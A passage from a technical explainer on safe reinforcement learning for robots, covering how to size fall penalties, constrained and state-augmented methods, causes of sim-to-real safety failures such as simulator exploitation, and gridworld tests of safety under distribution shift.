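
The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one may be enough. This is because the formula compares the most rewarding doomed state with the least rewarding viable one, and the robot may never have to choose between those two. In the shelf example, however, the continuous-time version of the formula is exact. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time while driving on the shelf, gains 1 per unit of time while falling, and earns nothing after reaching the far end. The shelf is 1 unit long, the robot's speed is 0.2, and a reward's weight shrinks by a factor of e per unit of delay. The required penalty is 4.4 if the fall lasts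 1 unit of time and 39 if it lasts 3.

In this example, making the robot more far-sighted lowers the required penalty only up to a point. A robot at the ledge must incur five units of negative reward to reach the far end. The more weight it gives to the future, the more of that negative reward it counts, and eventually the required penalty rises again.

### Other reward terms can raise the threshold

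The shelf robot needs a large penalty partly because its other rewards favour falling. Massiani and colleagues studied this interaction in a simplified satellite that fires a thruster to hold its distance from a planet and fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They computed the value function by brute force on a grid of about 120,000 states, with γ = 0.6, and varied only the reward.

When the satellite earned 1 point for being at rest in the desired position, and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. A satellite on its way to failure cannot collect that point, so the task reward does not encourage failure. The required penalty rose to 111 when the satellite was rewarded for any position within 1 unit of the target, at any speed. Designers often loosen a reward in this way to give more frequent feedback. However, a satellite moving too fast to stop still collects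 the reward as it passes the target, and a mild penalty does not outweigh that reward.

A third version of the reward subtracted 1 point per step when the satellite moved fast, plus the square of its thrust. This version needed the largest failure penalty, 136, even though it seems cautious. The satellite now lost points for slowing down and steering away from danger, so some safe states were worth less than states from which it was bound to fail.

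Rewards for walking robots contain many penalties that apply in safe states. The Go1's fourteen penalties, for example, mostly apply while the robot is still able to stay upright. Each may be sensible alone, but together they lower the value of staying up, so a larger fall penalty is needed to discourage falling. If the penalties outweigh the positive terms, the robot can even get more total reward by ending the episode early, a problem Kim and colleagues had to manage on HOUND. Rewarding safe states has the opposite effect and can reduce the fall penalty needed. The effect of a bonus for being upright is less clear, because a robot that is already toppling also receives it.

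Massiani and colleagues also tried a reward that is zero everywhere except at failure. Any positive penalty is then large enough, and the value function is zero inside the kernel and negative outside it. A designer who knows the dynamics can therefore compute which states are safe without choosing a reward for the task.

### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

In a deterministic world, a fall is either certain or impossible under a given policy. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so once the penalty is large enough to make a safe policy optimal, the designer can double it without affecting what the robot does. If every way of walking carries some chance of a fall, doubling the penalty can change the robot's behavior.

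The robot in the earlier example had a fast gait (10 points, 20% falls) and a careful one (7 points, 2% falls). If it can also stand still, which earns nothing and never ends in a fall, the behaviour that training favours depends on the penalty per fall. Training favours the fast gait when the penalty is below about 17 points, and the careful gait from there up to 350. Above 350, the careful gait's expected penalty exceeds the 7 points it earns, so the robot stands still. A very large penalty therefore prevents falls, but it doesn't produce the walking robot the designer wanted.

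If even a standing robot could be knocked over, every policy would carry some risk, and each increase in the penalty could change which policy is best. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances as long as there are some states from which the robot can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to harm performance and recommend limiting the probability of failure.

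The theorem also does not guarantee a safety margin. Inside the kernel, the penalty does not affect the value, so an optimal policy may follow the kernel's edge if that earns the most reward. A simulated robot can do this forever without failing, but a real robot's kernel has a slightly different edge, so the same path may end in a fall.

Even without randomness, a longest time to failure may not exist. For example, the closer a pole starts to its balance point, the longer it takes to tip over, with no upper limit. Models with smooth dynamics tend to have this property, and the theorem does not apply directly to them in continuous time. Massiani and colleagues consider the property an artefact in many cases, because real systems seem to fail within a bounded time even when a smooth model predicts otherwise.

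### Allowing a small risk

If the designer accepts a small risk, such as one fall in a hundred trips, the penalty has to produce a policy that uses this allowance without exceeding it. Massiani and colleagues show, in an example with only two actions, that a penalty can fail to do this even when its value is exactly right.

One action is safe and earns nothing. The other earns 1 point and leads to failure. Let θ be the probability that the policy chooses the risky action. With γ = 0.1, the expected discounted reward is 0.1θ, and so is the expected discounted risk. If the budget for risk is 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. The penalty p arrives one step after the reward, so with a penalty in place of the budget, training maximises

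$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p).$$

If p is below 10, the bracket is positive and the best choice is θ = 1, which means certain failure. If p is above 10, the bracket is negative and the best choice is θ = 0. At exactly 10, the bracket is zero and every value of θ scores the same, so an algorithm that maximises this reward perfectly may return the policy that fails 10% of the time or the one that always fails.

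This result is compatible with *strong duality*, a standard theorem about constrained problems. The theorem guarantees that, with the right penalty, the best policy for the constrained problem is also a best policy for the penalised one, though other policies may be equally good. Many constrained problems have a random policy as their solution. A penalty can make that policy optimal only by making the actions it chooses between equally good, and the reward then contains no information about how often to choose each.

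*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that patrols between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between its two options by coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

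Now suppose the robot earns 1 point per step at the base, λ₁ at the first site and λ₂ at the second. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, so it can satisfy at most one of the two requirements. If the larger weight is above 1, the robot goes to the site with that weight and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, every policy is optimal because the robot earns a point wherever it is. No choice of weights singles out a policy that meets both requirements.

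These examples require a policy that mixes its actions at random. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, look for deterministic policies instead, because random ones are harder to execute reliably and harder for mission planners to interpret and repeat. Their motivating case is an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa, where a more valuable sample justifies more risk. In a small example, the probability of failure may be at most 0.004 times the expected reward. Of the vehicle's three actions, the one with intermediate risk is the best that satisfies this limit, but training with a penalty does not lead to it, whatever the penalty's size. Training favours the most dangerous action when the penalty is below 125 and the safest when it is above 125.

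The following made-up numbers have the same pattern:

| Action | Reward | Risk of failure | Allowed risk | Score at penalty 100 | Score at penalty 125 | Score at penalty 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 5 | 0 | 0.020 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 7 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Most dangerous | 11 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward per unit of risk. When that amount is low, the dangerous action's extra reward outweighs the penalty for its extra risk, but a penalty high enough to rule that action out also makes the middle action score below the safest one. If random choices were acceptable, the vehicle could do better than the middle action by taking the dangerous action 42% of the time and the safest one otherwise, which carries the same risk of 0.02 and earns 7.5 points on average. But the penalty that permits this mixture,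 125, also permits every other mixture of the two actions, so it cannot single this one out, as in the two-action example.

Such jumps also make the result sensitive to small errors in the simulator. At a penalty of 120, the dangerous action has the highest score, 5.24. If its simulated risk were 0.052 instead of 0.048, a difference of 0.4 percentage points, it would score 4.76 and training would favour the safest action.

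Ayton and Williams add that there is no general way to find a good penalty in advance. Designers have to choose a value, solve the problem, compute the resulting policy's probability of failure and try again. In the example above, they could repeat this indefinitely without reaching the policy they want.

### Adding the running cost to the state

Part of the trouble is that the policy does not know how much of its budget it has used. A robot that may overload its gearbox ten times per trip should behave differently after the ninth overload than after the first, but the ordinary state contains no count. *State augmentation* adds it. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, include the cost accumulated so far in the state and charge a penalty only when an episode exceeds the budget. If R is the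 ordinary return of an episode, D its total cost and d the budget, training maximises the average of

$$\tilde R = \begin{cases} R, & D \le d,\\ R - \lambda D, & D > d. \end{cases}$$

The first ten overloads cost nothing. With the eleventh, the robot pays for all of them.

A designer can therefore calculate a weight that is sufficient to enforce a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. Suppose the best return without any limit is 100, the best return for a policy that never exceeds the budget is 60, the budget is 10, and the designer wants no more than 5% of episodes to exceed it. A weight of 80 is enough, because each episode that exceeds the budget then loses more than 800 points. A policy that exceeded it in more than 5% of episodes would lose over 40 points on average and do worse than the best policy that never exceeds it. For a limit of 1%, the same calculation gives a weight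 of 400. As λ grows without bound, the best policy never exceeds the budget. A limit on the average cost also has a sufficient weight, with a slightly more complicated formula.

This reward is sufficient to enforce a limit on average cost but is not equivalent to one. An average limit lets many low-cost episodes offset a few high-cost ones, while this reward penalizes each high-cost episode separately. The resulting policy respects the limit but may give up reward that the limit would have allowed. Jiang and colleagues do prove equivalence, after small changes to the penalty, for two other kinds of limit, one on the probability of exceeding the budget and one on the expected excess. In both cases, each λ yields the best policy for some level of risk, but the designer has to search for the λ that gives the desired level.

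There may be no λ that produces a given level of risk. In the three-action example, the vehicle makes only one choice, so its accumulated cost provides no useful information when it decides. Every λ still leads to one of the two extremes, a risk of 0 or 0.048, and none leads to 0.02.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the penalty weights themselves to the state. During training, the policy learns how to behave for every combination of weights. During use, the robot keeps adjusting the weights according to what has happened. Written for a cost with an average budget of d per step, the rule is

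$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\bar c_k - d)\big),$$

where c̄_k is the average cost over the latest stretch of steps and η is a small step size. Overspending raises the weight and makes the robot more careful, and underspending lowers it again. The weight acts as a memory of the accumulated excess.

On the patrol task, this rule makes the robot switch between policies, none of which is right on its own. In the experiment, the robot stays at one site for a while, falls behind on the time it must spend elsewhere, and then moves on. It doesn't spend the required third of its time at the first site in any ten-step stretch, but it does on average over all stretches. In a larger version, a robot had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

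Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the long-run average costs satisfy every limit with probability one. The reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2 per step, where B is the largest difference between a single step's cost and the budget. With B = 1 and η = 0.01, that is 0.005 points. The guarantee applies to the whole run and not to any policy along the way. Engineers therefore cannot copy the current policy onto a robot and stop the updates, which have to continue for as long as the robot is in use.

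This is appealing for transfer from simulation because the weights respond to real costs. If a floor is more slippery than the simulated one, each fall makes the robot more careful. But the proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the policy for each weight is optimal under the dynamics in which the robot operates. The robot also has to exceed its budget before it corrects itself, which may be acceptable for energy use or time away from a site, but less so for falls that break the machine. Both kinds of augmentation also require measuring the cost on the real robot.

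Where no excess is acceptable, Sootla and colleagues proposed in 2022 to track the remaining budget in the state and set the reward to minus infinity once that budget is negative. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a difference of potentials that depend on the running cost. Because the running cost and its potential can grow without limit, a policy that keeps exceeding the budget keeps incurring penalties. The penalty can therefore change which policy is best, unlike the standard reward shaping it resembles. Each penalty is bounded, which makes the method easier to analyse and avoids the extreme values of the earlier one.

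### The practical cost of a very large penalty

Simple penalties are still widely used and can perform well. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, in which penalty methods outperformed algorithms designed to handle constraints. In their theory, a penalty a thousand times too large does no harm, but the theory describes exact solutions, while a learning algorithm has to work from samples.

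Suppose a robot falls in 1% of episodes and each fall carries a penalty of 10,000 points. In a batch of 100 episodes, each fall lowers the average return by 100 points, and the number of falls varies from batch to batch. The standard error of the batch average is about 99 points. If two gaits differ by 3 points in ordinary reward, the learner needs about 110,000 episodes to bring the standard error down to that difference. With a penalty of 20 points, it would need only one. A large penalty therefore obscures differences in task reward when the policy is already fairly safe and only its performance is left to improve.

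Early in training, when falls are frequent, the same penalty can teach the robot not to move, so it never gathers the experience it needs to learn to walk safely. Massiani and colleagues mention this loss of exploration as well as numerical problems, and recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) notes that current penalty methods still need careful tuning and often large factors. Methods that adjust the weight automatically during training were a response to this problem.

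Neural networks add a difficulty that tuning may not solve. With a large penalty, the true value function drops sharply at the edge of the viability kernel. A network tends to smooth out this drop, making safe states near the edge look worse than they are and doomed states look better. The theorem relies on values inside the kernel being independent of those outside, and Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that this independence fails once a network approximates them. They call it an "important open question" whether some finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

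## Why a policy that is safe in simulation breaks its limits in reality

Even with a good penalty weight and the best policy for it, a robot may crash far more often in use than it did in the simulator. Several mechanisms can cause this. They produce different patterns in test data, and changing the penalty affects only some of them.

### The penalty stops acting when training ends

If the simulator understates a risk, the policy can learn behaviour that earns less reward in reality than another option would. Suppose a delivery robot gains 2 points by cutting across a loading dock instead of taking a detour, but loses 100 if it crashes. In the simulator, 1% of crossings end in a crash, so the expected penalty is 1 point and training favours the shortcut. The real dock is smoother and 5% of crossings end in a crash, so the expected penalty is 5 points and the shortcut is 3 points worse than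 the detour.

During training, repeated crashes would have corrected the mistake, because each one would have lowered the return and pushed the network away from the shortcut. After zero-shot transfer the network no longer changes, so the robot keeps crossing the dock the same way after a crash. Over 1,000 trips it crashes about 50 times instead of 10. Some policies have a memory of recent observations and can adjust to a slippery floor, but only in ways they learned in the simulator.

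A penalty above 200 points would have kept the robot off the dock. But to choose it, the designer would have to know that the simulator understates the risk there, and the higher penalty would also apply where the simulator is right. For example, if another shortcut earns 1.5 points and has a 1% crash rate in both simulation and reality, the robot would take it at a penalty of 100 but not at 200. If the simulated crash rate on the dock were zero, no penalty, however large, would keep the robot off it.

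Engineers can check for this cause by scoring real trips with the training reward. If the shortcut scores higher than the longer route in the simulator but lower on the robot, the crash rates differ enough to reverse the choice of route. The check requires many trips, because a robot that crashes on 5% of trips still has about a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row without a crash.

### Small errors accumulate

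A simulator can badly understate a risk even when each step looks almost right. The *simulation lemma* puts an upper bound on how much these small errors can add up to. It is usually stated for rewards, but the same argument works for costs.

Let V_real(s) be the discounted cost that a policy can expect from state s onwards in reality, and V_sim(s) the same quantity in the simulator. Let ε be the largest *total variation* distance between the real and simulated dynamics. This means that, from any state and action, the probability of any event at the next step differs by at most ε. Let c be the largest cost of a single step. The immediate cost is the same in both worlds, so the difference comes from what follows:

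$$V_{\text{real}}(s) - V_{\text{sim}}(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\big[V_{\text{real}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big].$$

The first bracket applies two different dynamics to the same function. That function lies between 0 and c/(1 − γ), and the simulator puts at most ε of the probability in the wrong place, so the bracket is at most εc/(1 − γ). The last term is the original difference again, one step later. If Δ is the largest difference over all states, then

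$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon c}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta,$$

and solving for Δ gives the bound on a policy's total cost C:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how long an error's consequences last, and the other reflects the number of steps at which an error can occur. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and c = 1, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by 9.9, where the maximum possible cost is 100.

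Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this overstates the worst case. The recursion adds a fresh error of ε at every step, even for probability that is already in the wrong place. Their exact version, written here for costs, is

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \frac{c}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which gives 9.0 for the same numbers. The difference matters more when the simulator is worse. At ε = 0.02 the older formula allows an excess of 198, which is impossible, and the exact one allows 66.

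Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of worlds that reaches the limit. In a robotics version, the simulated robot never falls, while the real one falls with probability 0.001 at each step, stays down, and incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. At fifty steps a second, the real robot falls after 20 seconds on average, which makes it useless for walking, even though the simulator's probabilities are never off by more than a tenth of a percentage point at any step. If each fall counted only once, the excess would be about 0.09 discounted falls, still nearly twice a budget of 0.05.

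Total variation is a harsh measure for robots, because it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a simulator always places the foot exactly one millimetre from where it really lands, the two distributions do not overlap at all. Then ε is 1 and the bound is useless. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the *Wasserstein distance* D_W instead, which measures how far one would have to move the probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Their Lemma 4.1 states that

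$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,D_W(s,a)\Big].$$

Here ξ stands for the randomized physical parameters and C_ξ for the cost in the simulator with those parameters. The inner average is over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation, with earlier steps weighted more. L_C is the maximum rate at which the real future cost changes between neighbouring states. If L_C is 5 per metre, γ is 0.99 and the simulator is off by a millimetre at every step, the excess is at most 0.5.

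Using this gentler measure requires assuming that future cost changes smoothly. That assumption fails beside a staircase, where one millimetre can decide whether a robot recovers or falls, and L_C becomes enormous. Both bounds also describe the worst case, in which every error raises the cost. In practice some errors cancel, and a policy that receives the robot's tilt as input can correct for the previous step's error. The real cost can even be lower than the simulated one.

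Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that checking a simulator only one step ahead can be misleading. The simulators were neural networks that predicted the movements of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Networks trained to predict one step at a time were slightly more accurate one step ahead than networks trained on their own longer predictions, but their errors were 2.6 times as large two seconds ahead. Deleting 30% of one design's connections preserved 90% of its predictive skill at one step but only 39% at two seconds. The data came from another simulator, so these figures show how errors grow but not how large they would be on hardware. An engineer who suspects that errors are accumulating should therefore compare simulated and recorded motion over the length of a stumble rather than over a single step of a fiftieth of a second.

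### Training uses up the safety budget

A constraint is supposed to keep the policy away from danger, but an optimal policy often sits exactly on the limit. As and colleagues give an example that needs only one decision. Put in terms of a robot, there are two routes, and each may lead to a busy aisle or a quiet one. In the busy aisle the robot earns 1 point and incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on, and in the quiet aisle it gets neither. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 4.95, one version of the example looks like this:

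| | Chance of the busy aisle, simulated | Cost, simulated | Chance of the busy aisle, real | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 55% | 4.95 | 60% | 5.40 |
| Route B | 50% | 4.50 | 55% | 4.95 |

In simulation, route A earns more reward than route B and only just stays within the safety limit, so the trained policy takes route A. In reality, route A exceeds the limit, while route B would have been safe. As and colleagues prove that such an example exists however small the simulator's error is. Training on randomized simulators does not help, because all the simulators in the example give the same result.

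The same thing tends to happen whenever more risk earns more reward, because a policy that stays below the limit gives up reward. If the simulator is as likely to overstate the risk as to understate it, a policy exactly at the limit will break it in about half of all deployments. A policy at half the limit would break it only if the real risk were more than double the simulated risk. Penalties remove the safety margin in a similar way. Training raises the robot's speed until going slightly faster would add as much in penalties for simulated falls as it earns in reward, and any extra falls in reality add to those already expected from simulation.

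If the simulated cost is almost exactly at the budget and the real cost exceeds it by about the simulator's known error, that points to this cause. On two real robots, As and colleagues saw part of this pattern: policies trained with ordinary domain randomization satisfied the limit in simulation and then broke it. Retraining with a smaller budget tests the explanation directly, because the real cost should fall too.

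It is harder to say how much smaller the budget in simulation should be. The simulation lemma gives an answer, but it is often unusable. If the real budget is 5 and the real cost could exceed the simulated cost by up to 9.9, the simulated cost would have to be −4.9 or lower, and costs cannot be negative.

### Training seeks out errors that favour the policy

The policy's actions determine which states it reaches, and training rewards it for reaching states where the simulator predicts better outcomes than would occur in reality. The simulator's errors therefore depend on what the policy does, although the discussion so far has treated them as independent.

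A policy that is safe in simulation can break its limits in reality even when the simulator's errors average to zero. Suppose a robot can use any of ten gaits, and with each one it really falls 5% of the time. For each gait, the simulator's fall rate is off by 3 percentage points, up or down with equal probability, so it is either 2% or 8%. Training picks the gait with the lowest simulated rate, and among ten gaits there is almost always one at 2%. The designer therefore expects a 2% fall rate, but the real rate is 5%. The gap between the simulated and real rates grows with more gaits to choose from or larger errors.

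Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the *simulation optimization bias*. For a policy trained on n randomly drawn simulators it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J_{\xi_i}(\pi)\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

On average over the draws of simulators, the score that training reports is at least as high as the best score any policy can achieve across the whole distribution, because a policy fitted to particular draws benefits from their peculiarities. Drawing more simulators reduces this difference but doesn't correct an error that all the simulators share.

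Shared errors have produced the best-documented failures. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a three-dimensional scan of the same room. In the simulator, Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it. Policies had learned to use this to cut corners, sometimes passing through space that no robot could cross and beating the shortest possible path. Collisions, which a safety penalty is meant to discourage, therefore helped the simulated robot reach its goal faster. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall.

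The effect made simulated results nearly useless for predicting success in the real room. Across the nine policies, the correlation between success in simulation and in the room was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. It rose to 0.844 after Kadian and colleagues changed a few simulator settings. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) notes that sliding is still on by default in Habitat, and reports one public codebase that used it for both training and testing.

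A more recent case involves a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, started with policies that had learned eight tasks from human demonstrations. As a comparison for their own method, they improved these policies by reinforcement learning in simulation without restricting what the hand could do. The success rates were as follows:

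| Task | Before, simulated | Before, real | After, simulated | After, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a ball into a goal | 3.7% | 13.3% | 91.1% | 20.0% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 0.0% | 50.0% | 99.8% | 37.5% |
| Picking up a credit card | 4.7% | 10.0% | 68.1% | 0.0% |
| Average of eight tasks | 1.8% | 37.8% | 61.8% | 17.8% |

The original policies did better in reality than in the simulator, where the objects' positions and physical properties varied more widely, so the simulator was not simply easier. Training raised the average success rate by 60 percentage points in simulation but lowered it by 20 in reality, which suggests that much of the improvement came from exploiting the simulator.

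The behaviour was also dangerous. In the ball task, the hand struck the table hard and trapped the ball, which worked only under simulated contact physics. In the light-bulb task, it twisted hard enough to pull the stand off the table. The reward for every task included small penalties for fast joint movement and abrupt changes of action, but they did not prevent any of this. Restricting the policy to actions it could already produce from real demonstrations avoided most of these failures. However, each task had only 8 to 24 real trials, and the unrestricted policy competed with the method the team was promoting, although they tried 150 configurations of it.

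A simulator's accuracy on recorded data gives little protection, because the recordings may not contain the states that a new policy will visit. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a published learned simulator until all of them predicted the test physics better than the original, one and eight steps ahead. Policies trained in 13 of the 18 copies failed to walk in the test physics, although the original simulator had produced policies that walked. The test used one robot on flat ground, in a physics model that Singh built, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

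A better check is to run the policy in a second simulator with a different model of contact. A good gait should still work there, but one that exploits the first simulator's contact rules should fail. Another check is to test several policies in both simulation and reality, as Kadian and colleagues did, and see whether those that do better in simulation also do better in reality. A low correlation does not prove exploitation, however. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between performance on a general simulated benchmark and on real robots, for policies that had learned from real demonstrations and had no chance to exploit a simulator. The correlation was 0.895 for simulations that matched the real set-up more closely.

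### An average hides the dangerous simulators

Domain randomization trains the policy in many simulators, but a real robot works in one world at a time. Suppose a designer uses two simulated corridors, a dry one in 90% of episodes and a wet one in 10%, and allows 0.05 falls per episode on average. The fast gait earns 10 points and the careful gait 7, as before, and their fall rates are now these:

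| | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 1% | 40% | 4.9% |
| Careful gait | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |

The fast gait satisfies the constraint and earns more reward, so training selects it. If the real corridor is wet, the robot falls in 40% of episodes, eight times the limit. This happens even though the simulator modeled both floors accurately, because the constraint limited the average fall rate across floors rather than the rate on each floor.

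A penalty of 20 points per fall leads to the same choice. Averaged over both floors, the fast gait scores 9.0 and the careful gait 6.7. On the wet floor alone, the fast gait scores 2 and the careful gait 6. Under this penalty, a policy that could detect the water would learn to switch to the careful gait on the wet floor. Under the average budget, it would still run fast on both floors, because that stays within the limit and earns the most.

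Adding variety to the simulation can make this worse, because the more episodes take place on easy floors, the more often a policy can fall on the wet one and still meet the limit. If the designer adds other dry corridors, so that the wet one makes up only 5% of episodes, a policy could fall there 81% of the time and still pass.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the compromise with a person strapped into a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, who wants to fly as low as possible and can only adjust the spring. Each planet has a setting that produces no launch. Someone who doesn't know which planet they are on and minimises the average height picks a setting in between, and is launched on both. The chosen setting also moves towards whichever planet came up more often in the sample.

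This failure is the easiest to detect before deployment because the simulator already contains the evidence. The designer only has to list the cost for each range of friction, mass or delay. A single average can hide high costs in a few of these ranges.

### Hazards and observations that the simulator lacks

Analyzing simulated costs cannot reveal a hazard that the simulator omits. Yu, Huey and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of a robot arm that has to reach a light bulb. In the real world a barrier stands in the way, but the simulator leaves it out, so the arm learns to take a straight path that runs into the barrier. Even a large penalty for hitting barriers would not prevent this, because the simulated arm never hits one and the penalty stays at zero whatever its weight.

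Gradual damage is another example. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a walking robot built for learning experiments on hardware, reports that the robot slowly wore holes in its feet as it learned. A simulator with rigid, indestructible feet can't represent this wear, so a policy that scrapes the robot's feet receives no penalty for it.

A learned simulator can omit even familiar hazards if they are missing from its training data. The published recording that Singh used contains 200 seconds of trotting and no falls. A network trained on it has no examples of falls or what leads to them, so a fall penalty has little to penalize. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in the separate physics model. The missing falls are probably one reason, though the recording was also very short.

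A policy can also fail because its cameras or other sensors pick up something unlike what it saw in simulation. Training adjusts a network's output on observations like those in the simulator. Its output on very different observations is a side effect of that training, and nothing makes it default to slowing down or stopping. In one experiment by Yu, Huey and colleagues, a policy that grasped a bottle in every real trial failed once cubes stood beside the bottle. The bottle and the hand had not changed, so the physics of the grasp did not cause the failure. When the team added the cubes to the simulation and retrained the policy, the success rate recovered to 56%, but only on one side of the table.

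In such failures, the policy typically behaves well until a new object appears, then fails abruptly, often in a way it never did in the simulator. Removing the object restores the earlier behaviour.

### Which errors a better penalty could repair

A policy that is safe in simulation can break its limits in reality because of errors in the dynamics, in perception or in the specification of what counts as safe. Theoretical analysis can separate some of these errors. For example, *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives one bound on lost performance for errors in the dynamics and rewards, and another that also covers errors in the observations.

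Engineers can often tell whether a failure came from the dynamics, perception or specification by replaying the run. They start the simulator in the recorded state and apply the recorded actions. If the simulated motion diverges from the recorded motion, the simulator's dynamics are wrong. If it matches, they can give the policy exact positions from an external tracking system instead of its own sensor readings. Sensible behavior under those conditions would point to perception. If the recorded cost stayed within its budget even though anyone watching would have stopped the robot, the specification is at fault. Engineers also need to check the replay code. Singh found that the published evaluation code for the ANYmal simulator fed it each command one step late, which could easily be mistaken for an error in the dynamics.

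**Dynamics.** A larger penalty can compensate for the simulator's errors if the hazard sometimes occurs in simulation and the designer knows roughly how far off its simulated rate is, as on the loading dock. The larger penalty makes the robot more cautious everywhere. Penalties on torque or abrupt commands work less directly, by keeping the robot where the simulator is more accurate. If the policy has found an exploit, a penalty aimed at it may help. For example, a penalty for touching walls would probably have discouraged the sliding in Habitat. But somebody has to discover the exploit first, and Yu, Huey and colleagues describe the resulting cycle of training, deploying and adjusting the reward as tedious.

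**Perception.** A penalty depends on the simulated state, not on what the camera shows, so no penalty weight can make a policy recognise an obstacle it has never seen. A penalty on speed might make a collision with that obstacle less severe, but preventing the collision requires more varied training images, better sensors or a separate check on the robot.

**Specification.** The natural way to fix a specification error is to change the reward, usually by adding a new term rather than increasing a weight. For example, the simulator in which the robot hand struck the table also computed the force of the blow, so the designer could have penalised it. This would not work for worn feet in a simulator that does not model wear. An average budget that permits falls on wet floors is also a specification error, which the designer can correct by setting a separate limit for each floor. A tighter budget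 can add a missing safety margin, but choosing the size of the margin requires an estimate of how wrong the simulated dynamics are, which the simulator alone cannot provide.

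## Tests of safety under changed conditions

Researchers test whether a trained agent stays cautious when conditions change by freezing its policy, changing its environment and counting the accidents. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes to the starting position, the dynamics, the reward, the observations and the way a computer runs the policy. In its examples, an agent moves around a small grid and loses 10 points for hitting an obstacle. The change in dynamics makes obstacles move that stood still in training, and the change in observations shifts the agent's view by one cell. Early tests mostly changed the map and kept the physics and the penalty the same, so an agent that had really learned to avoid the hazard should have passed.

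### New maps with the same physics

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built an early demonstration, the lava world, in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent must cross a bridge over a lake of lava. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. This reward covers everything the designers want, including staying out of the lava. They trained two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on a single map, then moved the bridge up or down by one cell. The average returns on the changed maps were −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

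These averages do not show how often the agents fell into the lava. An agent that bumps into a wall for all 100 steps of an episode is perfectly safe but still scores −100. The test shows that training on one map is not enough. An agent that always sees the same bridge can memorize the route, and nothing in its training distinguishes avoiding lava from avoiding those particular cells.

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) varied the number of training maps and counted how often the agent fell into lava. Each map was a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for entering the lava and got nothing if it did neither within 50 steps. A standard deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each possible move, still entered the lava on some unseen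 maps after training on 1,000 others. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly in similar grids after training on 10,000 maps, although that work did not measure safety.

They also tried two fixes. One averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks. The other added a *blocker*, a classifier trained on past accidents to block dangerous moves. Both reduced the number of falls. With more than 100 training maps, however, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the plain agent, probably because it was also blocked from making safe moves.

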